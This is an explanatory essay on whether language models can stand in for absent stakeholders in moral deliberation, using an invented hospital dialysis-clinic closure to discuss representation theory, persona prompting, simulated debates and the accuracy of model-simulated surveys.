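# Can language models represent affected stakeholders' perspectives in moral deliberation?

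## What does it mean to represent someone in moral deliberation?

Moral deliberation is reasoning, alone or with others, about what ought to be done when a decision affects other people. Hospital ethics committees do it, as do families deciding on a relative's treatment. A stakeholder, or affected party, is anyone whose interests are at stake in the decision, whether or not they help make it. Most don't, because they may be too numerous to consult, too ill to answer, or simply overlooked. Researchers have begun to ask whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could supply some of what these absent people would have contributed.

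In an invented case, a hospital board is considering whether to close its evening dialysis clinic. The clinic's patients have kidney failure and come three times a week, for about four hours, to have their blood cleaned by a machine. Many have day jobs, including a 52-year-old bus driver who works the early shift and comes straight from the depot. Another patient ran a corner shop until a stroke last month left him unable to follow a discussion of his own treatment. Carers drive some of the patients home, and several nurses chose the evening shift because it fits around their children. The savings from closing the clinic would shorten waiting times for patients elsewhere in the hospital, who don't know that the board is discussing anything that affects them.

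Each of these people has a perspective on the closure, made up of interests, preferences, reasons and experience. The bus driver's interests are whatever makes his life go better or worse, such as his health and his wage. His preferences are how he ranks the options. He might most want to keep the clinic and, failing that, to dialyse at home. His reasons are the considerations behind that ranking, and they may surprise the board. Perhaps he minds the lost income less than becoming the man who is always off sick. His experience includes what he has learned from living with the treatment, such as that he could not safely drive a bus straight after a session.

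These parts can differ. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin distinguished what people want from what is good for them regardless of what they want. A questionnaire can establish what people want, but not what is good for them. Iris Marion Young, whom the entry also discusses, used "perspective" more narrowly, for the social meanings that show in the questions people raise. This matters because a patient may bring the board a question that none of its members would have thought to ask.

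### Why moral theories make room for absent people

Adam Smith, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher and economist, based his moral theory on sympathy, by which he meant imagining how we would feel in another person's circumstances. A board member who pictures herself arriving at the clinic after a day's work is doing what Smith described. Smith knew that this exercise was fallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adam Smith’s Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that imagined circumstances never have the intensity of real ones, and that we can even feel, on behalf of a gravely ill infant, a suffering that the infant does not have. Smith's corrective was the impartial spectator, an imagined observer who is well informed and has no stake in the matter. A feeling merits moral approval only if such a spectator would share it. To judge as this spectator would, the board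 has to know about the exhaustion that follows dialysis.

John Rawls, the twentieth-century American philosopher, proposed a different exercise, the original position, in which people choose principles of justice from behind a veil of ignorance. They know general facts about society and psychology but not their own class, talents, religion or aims in life. Rawls designed the exercise for a society's basic institutions, but a board member can apply it to clinic timetables. She can ask what rule for closing services she would accept if she might turn out to be the bus driver or a patient on one of the waiting lists. Critics objected that the agreement is hypothetical and so binds nobody. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, Rawls answered that its purpose is to work out what our own convictions already commit us to.

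Rawls sought impartiality by taking identities away. *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) proposes the reverse, that a language model might have a "view from everywhere" because it has absorbed descriptions of a vast number of identities. Neuman offers this as a hypothesis and names an alternative, that a model merely averages the opinions in its training text. Such an average would not be impartial between the people in the clinic case, since some of them will have written far more than others.

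The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas held that a norm is valid only if everyone affected approves of it, or could approve of it, as participants in a practical discourse. In such a discourse, people exchange reasons, anyone may speak, and nobody coerces anyone. He called this the discourse principle. Under a companion principle, everyone affected must be able to accept the norm's foreseeable consequences and side effects for everyone's interests. Unlike Kant's test of a moral rule, which a person can run alone, Habermas's test needs other people, so imagining their views is not enough. Habermas (1998) calls each individual's yes or no "nonsubstitutable".

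The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Jürgen Habermas* points out that no real discussion can include everyone affected, some of whom may not be born yet. Habermas therefore has to allow "advocatory" discourse, in which participants imagine the points of view of people who are absent. This nearly removes the contrast between discourse and solitary reflection.

Monti (2026), in *On the Discourse Ethics of Large Language Models*, argues that a model could not be a participant in such a discussion. A speaker in Habermas's sense claims that what they say is true, appropriate and sincere, and these claims rest on the speaker's relations to the world, to other people and to their own inner life. Monti holds that chatbots have no such relations. How much a model could contribute therefore depends on the theory. On Smith's account or Rawls's, one well-informed reasoner can do much of the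 deliberating, so a tool that corrected the board's picture of its patients would directly improve the reasoning. On Habermas's account, the same tool might help the board imagine its patients better, but its output would not count as the bus driver's agreement.

### Three roles for a model

In empirical representation, people use a model as they would a survey, to learn what a group thinks. The board might ask what share of evening patients would give up work if the clinic closed, and what they would object to most. The model succeeds if its output matches the distribution of the patients' own answers. If a third of them would welcome daytime sessions, "patients oppose the closure" is a poor report even though it describes the majority.

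Matching a person's words may be the wrong test of a model that stands in for them in a group discussion. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* that requiring a model to copy every utterance is too strict, because many differences of phrasing change nothing, and also too lenient, because small errors can compound as a discussion goes on. They instead judge a stand-in by how closely the value of the group's outcomes to its members matches what it would have been if the person had taken part. Oddly, a stand-in could then vote against the person it represents and still count as good. If the bus driver is one of forty patients voting and thirty-five agree with him, a vote against him would not change the outcome. Jarrett and colleagues reduce this problem by taking the worst case over a range of decision procedures,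 though an absent person might still care about a misstatement that didn't affect any result.

A surrogate decides, or advises on a decision, in place of a person who cannot decide. If the evening clinic closes and the shopkeeper cannot decide what to do, a surrogate must choose between a daytime unit across town, dialysis at home and perhaps stopping treatment. The usual standard is substituted judgment, under which the surrogate chooses what the patient would have chosen. Nobody can check that choice against the shopkeeper's own, so researchers can only test a method on people who can still answer, and then argue that it also works for people who cannot.

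Substituted judgment follows the patient's own values, but one could instead ask a model what would be best for him. Political theorists draw a similar line between a delegate, who follows the expressed preferences of the people represented, and a trustee, who follows their own judgment of the best course. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what happens when a model switches from one to the other. They generated biographies of 100 imaginary American voters. In the delegate condition a model predicted each voter's choice on a policy. In the trustee condition it estimated how well each option would serve the voter over time, and the higher total won. One version scored each option from 0 to 100 for six successive five-year periods, u₀ to u₅, and added them up as

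U = Σ αᵗuₜ

where α close to 1 gives distant years nearly full weight.

On contested policies, weighting the long term pulled the votes towards the model's default, the answer it gave when no voter was specified. Agreement with that default rose from 57% to 72% for Claude Sonnet and from 63% to 83% for GPT-4o. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%. On questions where experts agree, the trustee votes moved towards the experts, but the models' defaults already matched the experts there, so the shift could reflect either better judgment or the same pull towards the default. And since the voters were imaginary, no one could say what was in their interests. A model asked to represent the shopkeeper's best interests may therefore give an answer that reflects a good deal of its own leanings.

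The third role is empathic response. Suppose the bus driver hears about the closure and writes to the hospital, and a model drafts the reply. The model succeeds if it identifies what he is feeling and why, and answers in a way that he recognises as understanding. If he is angry that nobody consulted him, a message about fear of illness fails, however warm its tone. Smith warned of this mismatch. Whether real empathy also requires the model to feel something is a separate dispute.

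### Accuracy and the right to speak for someone

A model could perform all these tasks well and still have no standing to speak for anybody. Pitkin's account of representation shows why. She wrote in 1967 that to represent is to make present again, and she identified four views of how that happens. On the descriptive view, a representative resembles the people represented. On the substantive view, a representative advances their interests, and on the symbolic view, they accept the representative as standing for the group. The formalistic view concerns only how the representative obtained the position (authorisation) and whether the people represented can sanction the representative or get a response (accountability).

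Accuracy is a form of resemblance, which is separate from appointment. A model whose output matched every evening patient's answers would resemble them perfectly, even though none of them had appointed it. If the patients elected a spokesman who misjudged half of them, he would still be their representative until they removed him.

Boards can start treating a model's output as representing a group without meaning to. The philosopher Wendy Salkin describes how audiences create informal representatives by treating someone's words as the group's own, or by relying on that person to learn what the group wants. The person may not have agreed to this or even know about it. Salkin stresses that being treated this way is not authorisation. She writes about people and organisations, but a model's output could acquire the same status. Once a board's minutes record that "patients feel" something because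 a model generated it, the output has a representative's influence without any patient having granted it.

Models are also hard to hold accountable. Jane Mansbridge, a political scientist, distinguishes giving an account of what one did from facing a penalty for doing it badly. A model can generate an explanation on request, but the patients cannot vote it out, and it would lose nothing if penalized. *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026), a set of guidelines for policymaking, therefore requires a named person to answer for each decision to which a model contributed, and bars that person from passing the responsibility to the model. The bus driver can complain to this person but is not represented by them, because they answer for the board's work and he had no part in choosing them.

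### How a language model produces a perspective

A language model starts out as a predictor of text. In pretraining, developers run it over an enormous body of writing and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next. People wrote most of that text, so it helps to pick up who is writing. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the hidden characteristics, such as values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express the idea as a mixture:

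p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here c is the text so far, u is the next utterance, and z is the unseen speaker's state of mind, including beliefs, moods and aims. In effect, the model samples a plausible speaker and then samples something that speaker would write. After the line "They're talking about closing the evening clinic", the next speaker might be a patient, a nurse, or a councillor with a budget to balance, and repeated runs should produce all three.

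Later training narrows the range of characters a model plays. Developers use curated conversations, human ratings and written principles to teach the model to play one character in particular, the helpful Assistant that users meet. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open-weight models play up to 275 roles and recorded their internal activity. The roles differed mainly in how closely this activity resembled the Assistant's. When given a role close to the Assistant, such as lawyer, the models typically adopted it but still identified themselves as an AI.

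Kang and colleagues measured how much further training harms a model's ability to imitate people. They compared seven pretrained models with their further-trained versions on five collections of real conversations. The further-trained versions assigned high probability to their own sentences and much lower probability to human ones. The pretrained models assigned about equal probability to both, as they should if their output resembles human talk. But pretrained models have other faults, such as straying off the subject and losing track of the speaker's aims. The largest model tested had 24 billion parameters, so the study doesn't show how large the gap is in today's leading systems.

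Most researchers nevertheless use the Assistant versions and tell them whom to imitate, a method called persona prompting. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) gives a typical template. A profile lists one attribute per line, such as political views, and then an instruction asks the model to predict "how this specific person would answer" a survey question. For the clinic, the profile might read: male, 52, bus driver, works full time, evening dialysis patient.

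Many people fit a profile like that. Kang and colleagues point out that two runs may produce two different men, one with a sick wife and one who lives alone, without any error by the model. The board could add attributes, but *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that finer categories leave fewer real survey respondents to compare with.

The alternative is to put one real person's data into the prompt, which makes the model a digital twin of that person. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a twin that would combine a citizen's earlier stated preferences with information about current proposals. Kang and colleagues find that samples of a person's own conversation can tie a pretrained model to that speaker, and earlier work did the same with long life stories. For the bus driver, the data might be a transcript of an interview about his job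 and treatment.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on chosen examples, so the new tendencies persist across prompts, whereas data in a prompt leave the model unchanged. Jarrett and colleagues fine-tuned models on the written opinions and critiques of people in Britain who had discussed political questions in groups of three to five. They wanted the models to produce what a particular group member would have written.

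None of these methods removes what the model learned earlier. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which compared human and model choices about who should receive a donor organ, uses the term "stakeholder mismatch" for the danger that a model's output reflects accidents of training or developers' assumptions instead of the values of the affected communities. Even if the bus driver's interview never covered home dialysis, a model built from it can produce a fluent opinion on the subject in his name, and a board member reading the page could not tell that opinion from the ones he gave.

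## Can a model work out who is affected and what they would object to?

A board can ask a model who stands to gain or lose if the evening clinic closes, and what each of them might say against the plan. This is a more modest request than asking for the bus driver's opinion, and nobody needs to treat the answer as testimony. If the model names someone the closure would not affect, the board loses a few minutes finding that out. Leaving out someone who would be affected does more damage, because a board that thinks its list is complete will stop looking.

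It is hard to tell when such a list is complete. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that helps doctors write clinical notes. The system affects patients who never use it, and possibly also their families, carers, insurers and hospital administrators. Because naming everyone can seem impossible, the paper advises designers to find the people with most at stake early and involve them throughout. The hospital board would then use the model's list to decide whom to contact.

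### Prompts that make a model look for people

If a user simply asks a model to list stakeholders, the list can change from one run to the next. *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks* (2025) compared 25 ChatGPT lists of the stakeholders in a space mission with a reference list. On average ChatGPT got about seven right, but which ones it got right varied. It never listed environmental factors, although the prompt said that these could count, and it often left out supporting services such as transport. Merging several lists would help recover stakeholders that only some lists include, but not those that every list misses.

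Researchers have therefore tried to structure the search. Sel, Shanmugasundaram and colleagues (2024), in *Skin-in-the-Game*, treated a moral decision as a choice of the action a that maximises

E[Agg(u₁(x), …, uₙ(x))]

where x is a course of events that might follow the action, uᵢ(x) is how well those events turn out for stakeholder i, and Agg combines the individual results into one. The choice of Agg is itself a moral question. One could add the results up, or look only at whoever ends up worst off. The model does not calculate any of this. Six prompts, given one after another, are meant to make it reason along these lines:

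1. Identify the stakeholders, including the main character, whose action is in question.
2. Explain the main character's motives and say whether they fit accepted social norms.
3. Imagine all the possible consequences for each stakeholder.
4. Take the place of each stakeholder in turn and judge how strongly the action affects you.
5. Describe the best and worst outcomes and how likely they are.
6. Summarise the outcomes, then give a verdict.

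The test questions described everyday actions and asked whether they were wrong. On one set, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 42% with a plain question, 52% when told to think step by step and 71% with the six prompts. GPT-4 improved from 78% to 86%. When Sel and colleagues added the steps one at a time, taking each stakeholder's place and assessing risk helped most, raising accuracy by up to 15%. Asking for "some" consequences instead of all lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy by 8%. Putting all the questions into a single message lowered it to 20%, worse than with no method. These models are long out of date, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

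More recent models still overlook people. Cooper and Velásquez (2026), in *Narration-of-Thought*, give the example of a council deciding whether to close two blocks of a street to cars. A model told to think step by step typically picks a side within a few sentences and rarely mentions the delivery drivers or the disabled people who need to reach the kerb. Cooper and Velásquez call it "stakeholder collapse" when written reasoning names at most one party with a stake in the outcome.

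Their remedy is a single instruction with five parts. Writing in the first person, the model must introduce a protagonist and what that person knows, list the stakeholders and what each has at stake, and trace the consequences of every available action for each stakeholder at least two steps ahead. It must then state what remains uncertain and finally decide.

Cooper and Velásquez tested the five-part instruction on 100 everyday dilemmas with four models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The models showed stakeholder collapse in 15% to 31% of answers when told to think step by step, but in only 0% to 1.2% with the five-part instruction (reported as under 1% in the abstract). In a dilemma about a project whose key member falls ill, one model went from mentioning only "the team member" to naming six parties, including the customers and the overworked colleagues.

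Much of the improvement came from a control prompt that simply told the models to explore every relevant perspective in detail, which cut collapse to between 0% and 3%. The five-part instruction mainly made the lists longer. On three of the four models, its answers named more parties than the control's in about nine out of ten comparisons. Most of this increase came from the instruction to list stakeholders. Leaving out the protagonist made no difference, so a board could probably skip the storytelling.

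A longer list of stakeholders is not necessarily a better one. Cooper and Velásquez used no human raters and had models count the stakeholders. With one version of the prompt, an Anthropic judge counted an average of 0.8 more stakeholders in an Anthropic model's answers than another company's judge counted in the same answers. Sel and colleagues had GPT-4 compare their lists with annotations in a dataset of everyday situations, and reported over 90% accuracy. Neither team showed its lists to anyone the decisions would affect.

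The test scenarios also gave the models part of the answer. *Beyond Verdicts*, a survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar of 69 papers on the moral competence of language models, found that almost all of them give the model a case in which someone has already picked out the facts that matter. Only three tested whether a model can tell that it needs more information. A hospital is more likely to have rosters and budgets, in which nobody has picked out those facts. These experiments don't show whether a model given a roster would flag that the same nurses always work evenings.

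### The dialysis clinic, worked through

Suppose the board types, "Should we close the evening dialysis clinic to shorten waiting times elsewhere? Think step by step." The answer might weigh the patients' convenience against the hospital's savings. Because it names two parties, it does not meet the definition of stakeholder collapse, but "the patients" groups together the bus driver, the shopkeeper who can no longer follow a discussion, and perhaps the people on the waiting lists.

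A better prompt would keep the instructions to list stakeholders, look two steps ahead and state what is uncertain. It would also add questions specific to the case. The table gives an invented example of what this prompt might produce.

| Instruction to the model | Party it may find | Draft objection |
|---|---|---|
| Divide each group by what its members could lose | Evening patients with day jobs | "I can't drive a bus after a session, so a daytime slot costs me a shift." |
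| Name those who cannot answer for themselves | Patients such as the shopkeeper | "A new unit with unfamiliar staff would frighten him." |
| Name those whose help the plan relies on | Carers, evening nurses, patient transport | "I can drive her home at ten at night, but not at noon." |
| Follow each option two steps ahead | Daytime dialysis patients | "If the evening patients join us, I may lose the slot that suits me." |
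| Ask who loses if nothing changes | Patients on waiting lists elsewhere | "I am waiting longer so that other people can keep their hours." |
| State what remains uncertain | The daytime unit's managers | "Nobody has checked whether we have the chairs." |

A model could easily miss the daytime patients, because they have never used the evening clinic and the closure would affect them only when displaced evening patients sought daytime appointments. It could also leave out the patients on the waiting lists, because they would benefit from the closure and a request for objections to it gives the model no reason to mention them. The board should also ask for objections to keeping the clinic open.

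### What simulated debates add

A list of objections doesn't show how anyone would answer them, so some researchers have copies of a model play different stakeholders and argue with each other.

The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics* describes a simulated ethics committee choosing among four policies for a Covid outbreak with too few ventilators for the patients. The committee had two versions, each with six personas who made opening statements, replied to one another and voted in secret. Both included a consequentialist, an intensive-care nurse, a disability-rights advocate and a virtue ethicist. One also had a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist, and the other had a Kantian and a legal specialist.

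Both panels voted four to two for the same policy, which ranked patients by their chance of survival and settled ties with a weighted lottery. Yet three of the four members who sat on both panels changed their vote from one to the other. On one panel, for instance, the nurse supported taking ventilators from patients who were getting worse, but did not on the other, where the legal specialist warned of the legal consequences. Each panel held only one debate, so chance may explain some of these changes.

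A committee could use such a simulation to see which arguments depend on who takes part. It would have to check the arguments itself, since the personas sometimes cited studies that do not exist. The post also acknowledges that a text debate has none of the hierarchy or emotion of a real committee, and that some injustices may never come up if the designer leaves out a persona. It does not settle who should decide whether a persona represents the group it is named after.

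Das, Leduc and Guha (2026), in *Conditional Endorsement*, built 3,200 personas from Canadian answers to an international survey of adult skills. They had GPT-5-mini play each persona and rate 20 policies from Canada's national AI strategy. Of the ratings for support, 99.5% fell in the upper half of the scale, compared with 56.4% of the ratings for personal benefit. Among personas who had never used a digital device, only 12.3% of the personal benefit ratings were in the upper half. The descriptions included how much technology each persona used, so the lower ratings from non-users may partly reflect the model's assumptions about such people.

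The researchers then paired agents that had rated a policy low with agents that had rated it high, and ran 1,533 dialogues. In 91.6% of them, the second speaker began by agreeing. The instructions probably encouraged this by telling each agent to respond to the other's latest point and add something new. The dialogues were better at producing practical detail than at exposing conflict. For example, one agent said that a training grant could interfere with a person's social assistance, which a government could check. Das and colleagues say that their simulation cannot replace consulting Indigenous communities, displaced workers or people without digital access.

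Agents also agree readily when the procedure pushes them to. Cooper and Velásquez ran debates in which models played a decision-maker, the person most affected and a third party. Plain debate produced full agreement in 6% of cases. When a moderator model wrote a compromise that took in everyone's requests and the agents had to accept or reject it, they all agreed in 95% of the debates that reached that stage. Cooper and Velásquez warn that this agreement is not the stakeholders' consent. Only four of the 246 votes were rejections. All four came from the agents playing the affected person or the third party, in cases where the compromise undermined what that party had at stake, and a board would probably learn more from them than from the 242 acceptances.

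Discussion can also change the moral standard that models apply. In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) had six models rate how acceptable it is to harm one person to benefit several, first alone and then in groups of two or three. The groups judged more like utilitarians, who assess actions by total welfare. Discussion raised the odds of a more approving rating by about 80% when the dilemma involved harming someone directly, such as by pushing them, but led to no significant change when the harm was indirect. Human groups shift in a similar way, though apparently for different reasons.

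These groups were copies of one model without stakeholder roles, and closing a clinic harms people indirectly, so the result doesn't show that agents in a simulated debate would sacrifice the evening patients to shorten the waiting lists. It is still a good reason to record each agent's conclusion before the discussion starts.

The experiment closest to the clinic case gives a stronger reason. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, had a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, play three roles at an outpatient clinic. The intake agent stood for patients' access, the provider for a bearable workload and the scheduler for efficient use of the clinic. Each rated the importance of patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time and the provider's overtime. The researchers then measured how far each agent still favoured its own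 role's concern:

RD = λ(own) − ½[λ(second agent) + λ(third agent)]

Here λ is the share of importance an agent gives to that concern, so a positive score means the agent gives it more weight than the other two do on average. Three roles under four clinic conditions gave 12 scores, all clearly positive at the start. After three rounds in which the agents saw one another's ratings and revised their own, only three scores were still clearly positive and six had reversed. When the agents also exchanged arguments, one score stayed positive, three reversed and eight showed no clear difference. In some conditions the agents disagreed more after the discussion than before, so they had not simply reached a consensus.

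Boresta and colleagues compared this with a fixed rule that moved every rating 35% of the way towards the group's average in each round. All 12 scores stayed positive, but this was guaranteed because shrinking the gaps between ratings does not change their order. Averaging did less damage, but that is not evidence of better judgment. A larger model might keep to its roles more firmly. Nobody compared the ratings with those of real patients or staff. A board that only wants objections can stop after collecting the opening statements, since it has no need to merge them.

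### Why a plausible objection is only a hypothesis

A model may write a plausible objection that nobody holds. *DOCKET* (2026) compared comments written by models with those that people and organisations sent to US government agencies about proposed rules. Industry wrote mainly about costs, law firms about the agency's legal authority and unions about safety, while individuals raised a range of concerns. The models' comments covered a narrower range. Users could tell a model which group to speak for, but the model lacked information about what that group wanted to raise. Predicting survey answers is a different task because someone has already chosen the questions.

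More simulation would not solve the problem. Sel and colleagues give a bound on the error in a model's estimate of how good an action is:

error < ‖G‖ · D + t, with probability at least 1 − σ²/(nt²)

G is the value of a course of events, ‖G‖ is its largest possible size, and σ² is its variance. D measures how far the model's predictions of what might happen differ from reality, n is the number of simulated courses of events, and t is a margin for chance. The board can make t as small as it likes by increasing n, but this doesn't reduce D. The bound also assumes that the model assigns the correct value to each outcome, which is much of what the board doesn't know. If a hundred simulated patients all complain about lost wages, the board still has only one model's guess.

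Guesses can still help people deliberate. In *The Empty Chair*, Fulay and Roy (2025) built a tool that transcribes a discussion, describes three absent stakeholders and drafts their points of disagreement. They tried it in a 19-person student assembly on making a university campus more sustainable. The students had volunteered, and most already cared about the subject. The tool often suggested the owner of a small local business, and the final list of questions for an expert panel included some about the cost to such businesses. Participants said the tool helped them discuss perspectives they had missed, though they found some of its questions too general.

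One student worried that the tool could become a poor substitute for bringing in different people, and suggested presenting its output as missing points instead of as characters. Others liked the characters' life stories because these made the concerns feel real. The invented stories are also a risk, because they make a guess look like a person's own account. The study measured the students' reactions but did not check the objections with any business owners. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) warns that simulated stakeholders may miss harms rooted in culture, emotion or life at the margins of society, and recommends using them only to prompt people's own ideas.

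The hospital board should therefore check its table with the people named in it, starting with open questions. If it first asks the bus driver whether he would lose wages, he will say yes, and the board will treat the objection as confirmed. If it first asks what worries him about the closure, he may talk about becoming the man who is always off sick, which was not in the table.

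## How well do models report what groups of people think?

Once the hospital board has a list of objections, it will want to know how many evening patients share them. It could give the patients a questionnaire, or it could write a persona prompt for each patient, have a model answer the questionnaire once per prompt, and count the answers. Researchers call the model's set of answers a simulated survey sample, or silicon sample.

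In 2023, Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short backstories based on participants in a large American election survey. The model's answers reproduced the opinion patterns of many subgroups, a property they named algorithmic fidelity. Dahiya (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, points out that Argyle and colleagues compared simulated groups with real ones but did not check whether each simulated person answered like the participant they were based on.

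In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues found that models trained on human ratings came closest to the opinions of wealthier, educated and liberal Americans. In 2024, Bisbee and colleagues found that simulated answers varied too little and changed with the wording of the prompt. The statistical links between people's characteristics and their opinions also differed from those in real data.

### Counting misplaced answers

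To say how wrong a simulated sample is, researchers need a measure of error. Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, uses total variation distance:

TVD = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|

Here pₖ is the share of people who chose option k, and qₖ is the share the model predicted. The distance is the share of answers that would have to move to another option for the two sets of shares to match.

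Suppose the board asks what patients would do if the evening clinic closed. In truth, 50% would move to daytime sessions, 30% would learn to dialyse at home and 20% would start missing sessions. The model predicts 70%, 25% and 5%. The gaps are 0.20, 0.05 and 0.15, which add up to 0.40, and the distance is half of that, 0.20. The model underestimates the share of patients who would miss sessions by a factor of four, and these patients are in the most danger, yet a distance of 0.20 may still sound tolerable.

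A prediction of 30%, 50% and 20% would also have a distance of 0.20, even though it gets the share who would miss sessions exactly right. The measure counts misplaced answers regardless of whose they are, so a board that cares about a small group has to look at that group's figure separately.

### Misportrayal and flattening

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested whether models describe groups as their members do. They recruited 3,200 people in the United States and covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers then told four models to speak from the perspective of each identity and collected 100 answers per identity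 from each model. The models were the mid-2023 versions of Llama-2-Chat, Wizard Vicuna Uncensored, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.

One question was about what it is like to have the identity in America today. Others were about political topics on which the groups tend to differ, or whether a message was offensive. Participants answered in their own words. The researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then checked whether a model's answer was closer to the nearest answer from a group member or to the nearest imitation by an outsider. They repeated the comparison with five other measures. Using all six measures on four models gave 24 comparisons per question for each identity.

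Misportrayal means describing a group as outsiders see it. On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the two political questions, they were significantly closer to the outsiders in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 for people with impaired vision, just over half for women and for Generation Z, and only 15 for White people. The judgments of offensive messages showed no such effect.

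One of GPT-4's answers to a question about immigration policy illustrates these numbers. Asked to respond as a person with impaired vision, the model focused on eyesight instead of policy, writing about "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

Wang and colleagues attribute this to what training text leaves out. Web pages rarely state who wrote them, so a model has little chance to learn which views on immigration come from blind authors. When the words "blind person" appear, the writer may well be sighted. White people seldom mention their own race because they treat it as the norm, so much of the text that mentions it comes from others.

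Speaking for others in this way has done harm before. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism, where relatives and carers often argued for medical treatment while autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma. Much of the writing about dialysis probably also comes from doctors, hospitals and relatives, so a model told to speak as a patient might express a clinician's concern about missed sessions.

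The second fault is flattening, which means making a group's members look more alike than they are. All four models gave less varied answers than people did on nearly every measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, the two GPT models usually filled only three in 100 attempts. When speaking as non-binary people, models often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, but one real participant used both "he" and "they", and another discussed who "qualifies" as non-binary at all.

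Wang and colleagues attribute flattening to cross-entropy, the penalty that pretraining minimises, which they argue favours likely answers over unusual ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If patients split 50/30/20 across three answers, the average penalty is 1.03 for a model that predicts that split and 1.19 for one that predicts 70/25/5.

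Later training would explain the finding better. If human raters keep preferring one kind of answer, a model gets the most reward by giving that kind every time. Dahiya blames this stage when models give one agreeable, average answer instead of the range of answers different people would give. All four models in the experiment had gone through some later training, so the experiment could not separate the two causes.

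The way a user phrases a question can also make a group look more uniform than it is. If the descriptions don't show which patients would miss sessions, the best guess for each patient is "daytime", and the count is 100/0/0. This total is useless as an estimate of how the group is divided, even though each guess is reasonable.

### Names, interviews and answer scales

Some of these errors depend on the prompt. Wang and colleagues replaced labels such as "Black man" with names such as "Darnell Pierre", because texts more often give their author's name than their author's race. This usually brought the answers for Black men and women closer to what members of those groups had written, though differences remained, and it improved the answers for White personas less.

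They also raised GPT-4's temperature, a setting that controls how random the output is. At 1.4, the model's vocabulary became as varied as people's, but only because it had started writing nonsense. Its responses were still less varied than people's on the measures of meaning.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) compared nine ways of introducing a persona on five open-weight models. Giving the persona's demographics in an interview format ("What gender do you identify as?") or implying them through a name reduced stereotypes and brought survey answers closer to those of real people. OLMo-2-7B outperformed Llama-3.3-70B, which is ten times its size, so a board can't assume that a bigger model will represent people better. Self-descriptions by non-binary, Hispanic and Middle Eastern personas were the most uniform and stereotyped. Up to 10.5% of the texts written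 for Hispanic personas were not in English, although every prompt was.

How a prompt presents the answer scale can reverse a result. In *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes*, Chuyao Wang (2026) had two small models answer 42 questions from the European Social Survey as real respondents from 30 countries. When asked whether gay men and lesbians should be free to live as they wish, the models ranked the countries in almost reverse order. For the main model, the correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.82. A low number means agreement on that question, but the prompt gave only the numbers. Most such reversals disappeared when the prompt labeled the two ends of the scale in words.

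Nearly all the remaining improvement came from naming the respondent's country. Adding it to age and gender raised the typical correlation between simulated and real country averages from −0.03 to 0.52. Adding details about income, politics and family brought no consistent improvement, and some made the results worse. Within a country, the typical correlation between simulated and real respondents' answers was below 0.03, whereas an ordinary statistical model using five demographic facts reached 0.21.

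A much simpler method, taking the average of neighbouring countries, ranked the countries about as well as the language model did and came closer to the true figures on 41 of the 42 questions. The two models had only seven and eight billion parameters, so larger ones may use personal details better. The board could still test whether a model uses these details by changing "bus driver" to "retired teacher". If the answers hardly change, the model is probably answering for "dialysis patient" in general.

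### A language model against the national average

In Imam's simulation of European populations, published in November 2026, a model receives the national result for a question and predicts how far a group, such as women under 30, departs from it. The model thus starts from a known figure instead of an imagined person. Imam trained this open-weight model on more than 12 million published group results from about 40 countries.

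The test included 278 questions that Imam had kept out of training. The language model's average distance from the published results was 0.0449, compared with 0.0556 for using the national figure for every group and 0.0509 for a statistical model that added each group's usual departure from the national figure. In a group of 1,000 people, that means about 45 misplaced answers instead of 56 or 51. The improvement is small, and the language model beat the statistical one on 168 of the 278 questions.

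Nearly all 278 questions came from survey series that the model had already met in training. Elsewhere it did slightly worse than the national figure:

| Survey | Distance using the national figure | Distance using Imam's model |
|---|---|---|
| 278 held-out questions, mostly from familiar series | 0.0556 | 0.0449 |
| Social attitudes | 0.0795 | 0.0815 |
| Public transport passengers | 0.0573 | 0.0607 |
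| Attitudes to migration | 0.0422 | 0.0508 |

General-purpose models did better on new questions. On a sample of these questions, Claude Opus 5.5 had an average distance of 0.0331, compared with 0.0468 for Imam's model. Both models received the national figure as a starting point. Imam founded the company that sells the simulation and has not released the model or its training data, which makes the results hard for others to reproduce.

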